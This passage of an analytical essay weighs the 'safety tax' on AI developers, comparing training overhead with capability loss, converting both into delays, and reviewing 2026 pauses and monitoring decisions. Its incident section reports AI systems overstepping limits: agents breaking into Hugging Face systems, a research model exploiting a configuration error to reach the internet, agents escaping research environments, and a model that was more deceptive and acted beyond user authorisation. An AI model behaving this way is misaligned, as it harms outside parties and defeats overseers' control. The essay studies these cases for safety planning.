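| Judging whether the next system is safe | The next system | Good, unless the method causes a long delay | Doubtful, because more attempts may repeat the same mistakes |
| Starting a rapid takeoff | The first unsafe project able to start one | Depends on the date much more than on the expense | Good enough, if it passes the necessary threshold |
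| Strategic advice in a final conflict | The other factions' best AI advisers | A high cost matters little | Poor, if the rivals find strategies that no group of people would |

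## Which shortfall a developer can better afford

If a developer must accept one of the two costs, extra training usually looks easier to afford than lost capability. The developer pays for training once per model, but a weaker product is at a disadvantage every time a customer compares it with a rival's. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and would earn $10 billion before its developer replaces it. A training overhead of 30% costs $300 million. If the safe model is instead slightly weaker and sells 5% less, the developer loses $500 million. Twice as many customers would double that loss, but the training overhead would still be $300 million.

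A developer that is ahead can also accept slower training, since it can take longer than its rival and still finish first. Extra time doesn't help if the safe design limits how well the system can perform. In the extreme case, which LessWrong calls "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so people have to deploy an unaligned system or none at all.

### When extra training isn't the cheaper option

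This argument assumes that the developer can buy the extra compute. If its largest training run already uses all the chips it can get, a 30% overhead forces it either to train on schedule and accept a worse model or to wait for more chips. Either way, its customers have a weaker model than the rival's customers at any given date, so the training cost becomes a recurring disadvantage. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes a formal model in which competing developers divide their spending between safety, which affects the chance of a disaster, and performance, which makes them more competitive, so spending more on safety leaves less for performance.

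Lost capability also matters less than lost time when a job needs only a certain level of it, as in Kokotajlo's rapid takeoff.

Many customers seem willing to use models well below the frontier. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, on a scale where GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI gives 161.7 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, and 143.6 to GPT-5.5 Instant, which followed in May. At the frontier's recent pace, that gap represents more than 15 months of progress. OpenAI presumably released Instant because it expected people to use it.

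The same pattern appears in OpenAI's release of 17 November 2026. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the prices in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI told customers many of its own employees use Sol by default. On one coding benchmark, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

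However, people who choose these models usually get something in return, such as a lower price or a faster answer. A safe system that was weaker than its rival and cost just as much would offer no such benefit. Sol is also barely weaker than Astra on that benchmark, so its popularity inside OpenAI is weak evidence of how customers would react to a large gap.

### Both costs in weeks

The two shortfalls are easier to compare as delays. Suppose the compute available for a training run grows g-fold each year for every developer. A safe method that needs k times the rival's compute has to wait t years, until gᵗ = k. The delay is therefore

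t = ln k / ln g

If compute grows fivefold a year, a 30% overhead causes a delay of about 8.5 weeks. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the delay falls to about five weeks.

| Training overhead | Delay if compute grows 5-fold a year | Delay if algorithms also improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 20% | 6 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
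| 30% | 8.5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 100% | 22 weeks | 13 weeks |

Dividing a capability deficit by the rate of progress converts it into a delay. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024, and an earlier estimate was about 15. At these rates, a system 3 points behind is 10 to 11 weeks behind.

On these figures, a 30% training overhead would delay a developer less than a three-point deficit would, but doubling its training compute would delay it more. The overhead and the deficit cause the same delay when the overhead is about 40% if only compute grows, or 70–80% if algorithms improve as well.

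A developer could also run the chips it already has for longer. If the rival's training run takes 13 weeks, a 30% overhead adds about four weeks, which is less time than it would take to get more chips. But the developer can't use those chips for its next model during the extra weeks, so the delays add up over several generations unless it can expand its supply.

### How long leads last

Whether a developer can tolerate a delay depends on its lead, and leads have become short. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for almost a year after its release in March 2023, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a record run. Between February 2024 and June 2026, another 16 models took first place and lost it. Based on their release dates, their median time at the top was 48 days, or about seven weeks. A developer with a seven-week lead would still be ahead after a five-week delay, but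 not after the 10 or 11 weeks that a three-point deficit represents.

Seven weeks is probably too pessimistic, because in half of those cases the model that took over came from the same company. A better measure of a lead is the time until a different developer releases a model that scores at least as high. For the same 16 models, the median was about 13 weeks. OpenAI matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after 16 days, but nobody outside OpenAI matched its o3 model for 216 days. A 13-week lead would cover the 30% overhead or the three-point deficit, but doubling the training compute would use up all of it, even if algorithms kept improving.

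These leads are imprecise. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored only 0.15 points below o3, and a slightly higher score would have cut o3's lead from 216 days to 84. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5, which took first place in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a three-point deficit could easily be measurement error. The index also depends on public releases, so it doesn't capture any lead a company has in models it is still testing.

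Open-weight models are further behind. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, 19 weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level. In June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about 30 weeks behind the first model to reach its level. A developer whose only unsafe rivals used open-weight models could therefore accept a considerably larger shortfall, perhaps including a doubling of its training compute.

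### If the lag doesn't stay constant

These conversions all assume that the safe developer stays the same number of weeks behind. This would be true if k were constant, progress continued at a steady pace, and being behind did not make it harder to keep up. None of these is guaranteed. A developer with a weaker product may earn less and so buy fewer chips for its next model. If AI systems do more of the research, the developer with the best system may also make faster progress.

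A constant lag in weeks can mean a growing gap in capability. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advanced by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A developer who was always ten weeks behind would have trailed by about 1.5 points in the earlier period and almost 3 in the later one.

The worst case is a safety measure that rules out whatever is driving progress. Since September 2024, models that don't reason at length before answering have improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier has improved by 14. A developer whose alignment proposal excluded reasoning models would have fallen about 8 points, or 30 weeks, further behind each year. This may overstate the effect, because companies would presumably have put more effort into other models if they couldn't build reasoning ones.

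### What developers accepted in 2026

The setbacks that leading developers accepted in 2026 give some idea of what they could tolerate. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), published in August, described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

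The pause took time, and it also led to a continuing training cost. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that this takes about 20% of the inference compute it covers. If the same percentage applied to all training compute, the delay would be 3.5 to 6 weeks. The true figure should be lower, because pretraining doesn't involve tools. OpenAI doesn't plan to pass the expense directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

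OpenAI accepted a loss of capability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. It also warned other users that safety checks might sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

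Most customers could still use Astra for most of their work, and OpenAI planned to widen access later. An unrestricted Astra might also have caused OpenAI serious legal and political trouble. OpenAI's decision therefore shows that a developer can tolerate withholding a dangerous ability that few customers need, but losing a few points on ordinary office work could be much harder to accept.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape.

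The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half the time a typical model spends at the top of the ECI. The formula gives the same delay for a training overhead of roughly 12–20%. The pauses could have delayed releases by less than 25 days, because some work continued, or by more, because some projects stayed on hold for longer.

Since then, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company built an "offline world" of stored web pages for agents to practise on. Building and updating this collection makes training more expensive. Using stored pages could also make agents less capable if they learn less from them than they would from live websites, though OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training.

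The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but in tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, so OpenAI lost an improvement by shelving it.

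Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra mostly caused a delay, though at the end of September it had looked like a loss of capability. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra does everything that GPT-6.1 Astra would have done.

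| Decision | Main cost | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack | Time | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Monitoring during reinforcement learning | Training | About 20% of the inference compute it covers |
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities | Capability | One kind of work, plus occasional interruptions to others |
| OpenAI's September pause | Time | 11 days |
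| Training without live internet access | Training, possibly capability | Unknown |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Capability, which became mostly time | About 2.5 to 7 weeks |
| Anthropic's pause of some training environments | Time | Only part of its training |

Anthropic was more reluctant to slow down at first. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios noted that this difference could put the companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. Anthropic also paused some of its training environments in 2026.

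Anthropic changed its safety policy that year and no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles Hubinger's definition of training competitiveness, which also lets a developer give up only a lead it already has. When first place typically changes hands after seven weeks, a developer will often be unable to claim a significant lead. If every company adopted the same rule, at most one of them would be committed to pausing at any time, and the others would be free to catch up while it paused.

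OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that had already become public or soon would, and carrying on could have driven away customers and invited regulation. Companies also don't usually announce the safety measures they reject as too expensive, so the known cases are a biased sample. They still show that a leading developer can lose several weeks in half a year and release competitive models. None of the delays was long enough to show whether a developer could survive losing several months.

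### A tax that changes with capability

OpenAI now treats some of these delays as a normal part of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, acknowledges that the company's new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". How long these delays continue depends on whether more capable systems need more or less safety work.

A safety tax function gives the spending on safety needed to keep risk acceptably low at each level of capability. If researchers can solve a safety problem permanently, the required spending rises as systems become dangerous and later falls almost to zero. If the problem requires ongoing work, some spending continues indefinitely. Spending could also reach a high peak and then fall to a small permanent amount.

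OpenAI's monitoring rules show how suddenly the requirement can rise. On 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it extended monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools. A small increase in capability can therefore require much more monitoring if it takes a system across such a threshold.

A permanent training overhead of 10% would keep a developer two or three weeks behind, which most leading developers could tolerate. If the overhead briefly peaked at 200%, the delay would be about 21 weeks even with improving algorithms, longer than most recent leads. A developer that couldn't accept that delay could sell weaker systems, below the dangerous level, while it worked on the problem. It would then accept a capability shortfall to avoid a training cost, and its rivals would get further ahead the longer the peak lasted.

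The height of the peak also depends on how much risk a developer will accept. A reckless rival needs less safety work at every level of capability, but it may still want its systems to obey their owners and not attack other companies. If the safe developer has a 30% overhead and the rival 10%, the safe developer needs about 18% more compute than the rival.

If the systems that need the most safety work are still to come, using part of a lead now leaves less of it for them. A developer with a 13-week lead could use five weeks of it on a 30% overhead for today's systems and still be in front, but it would have only eight weeks left when it reached those later systems.
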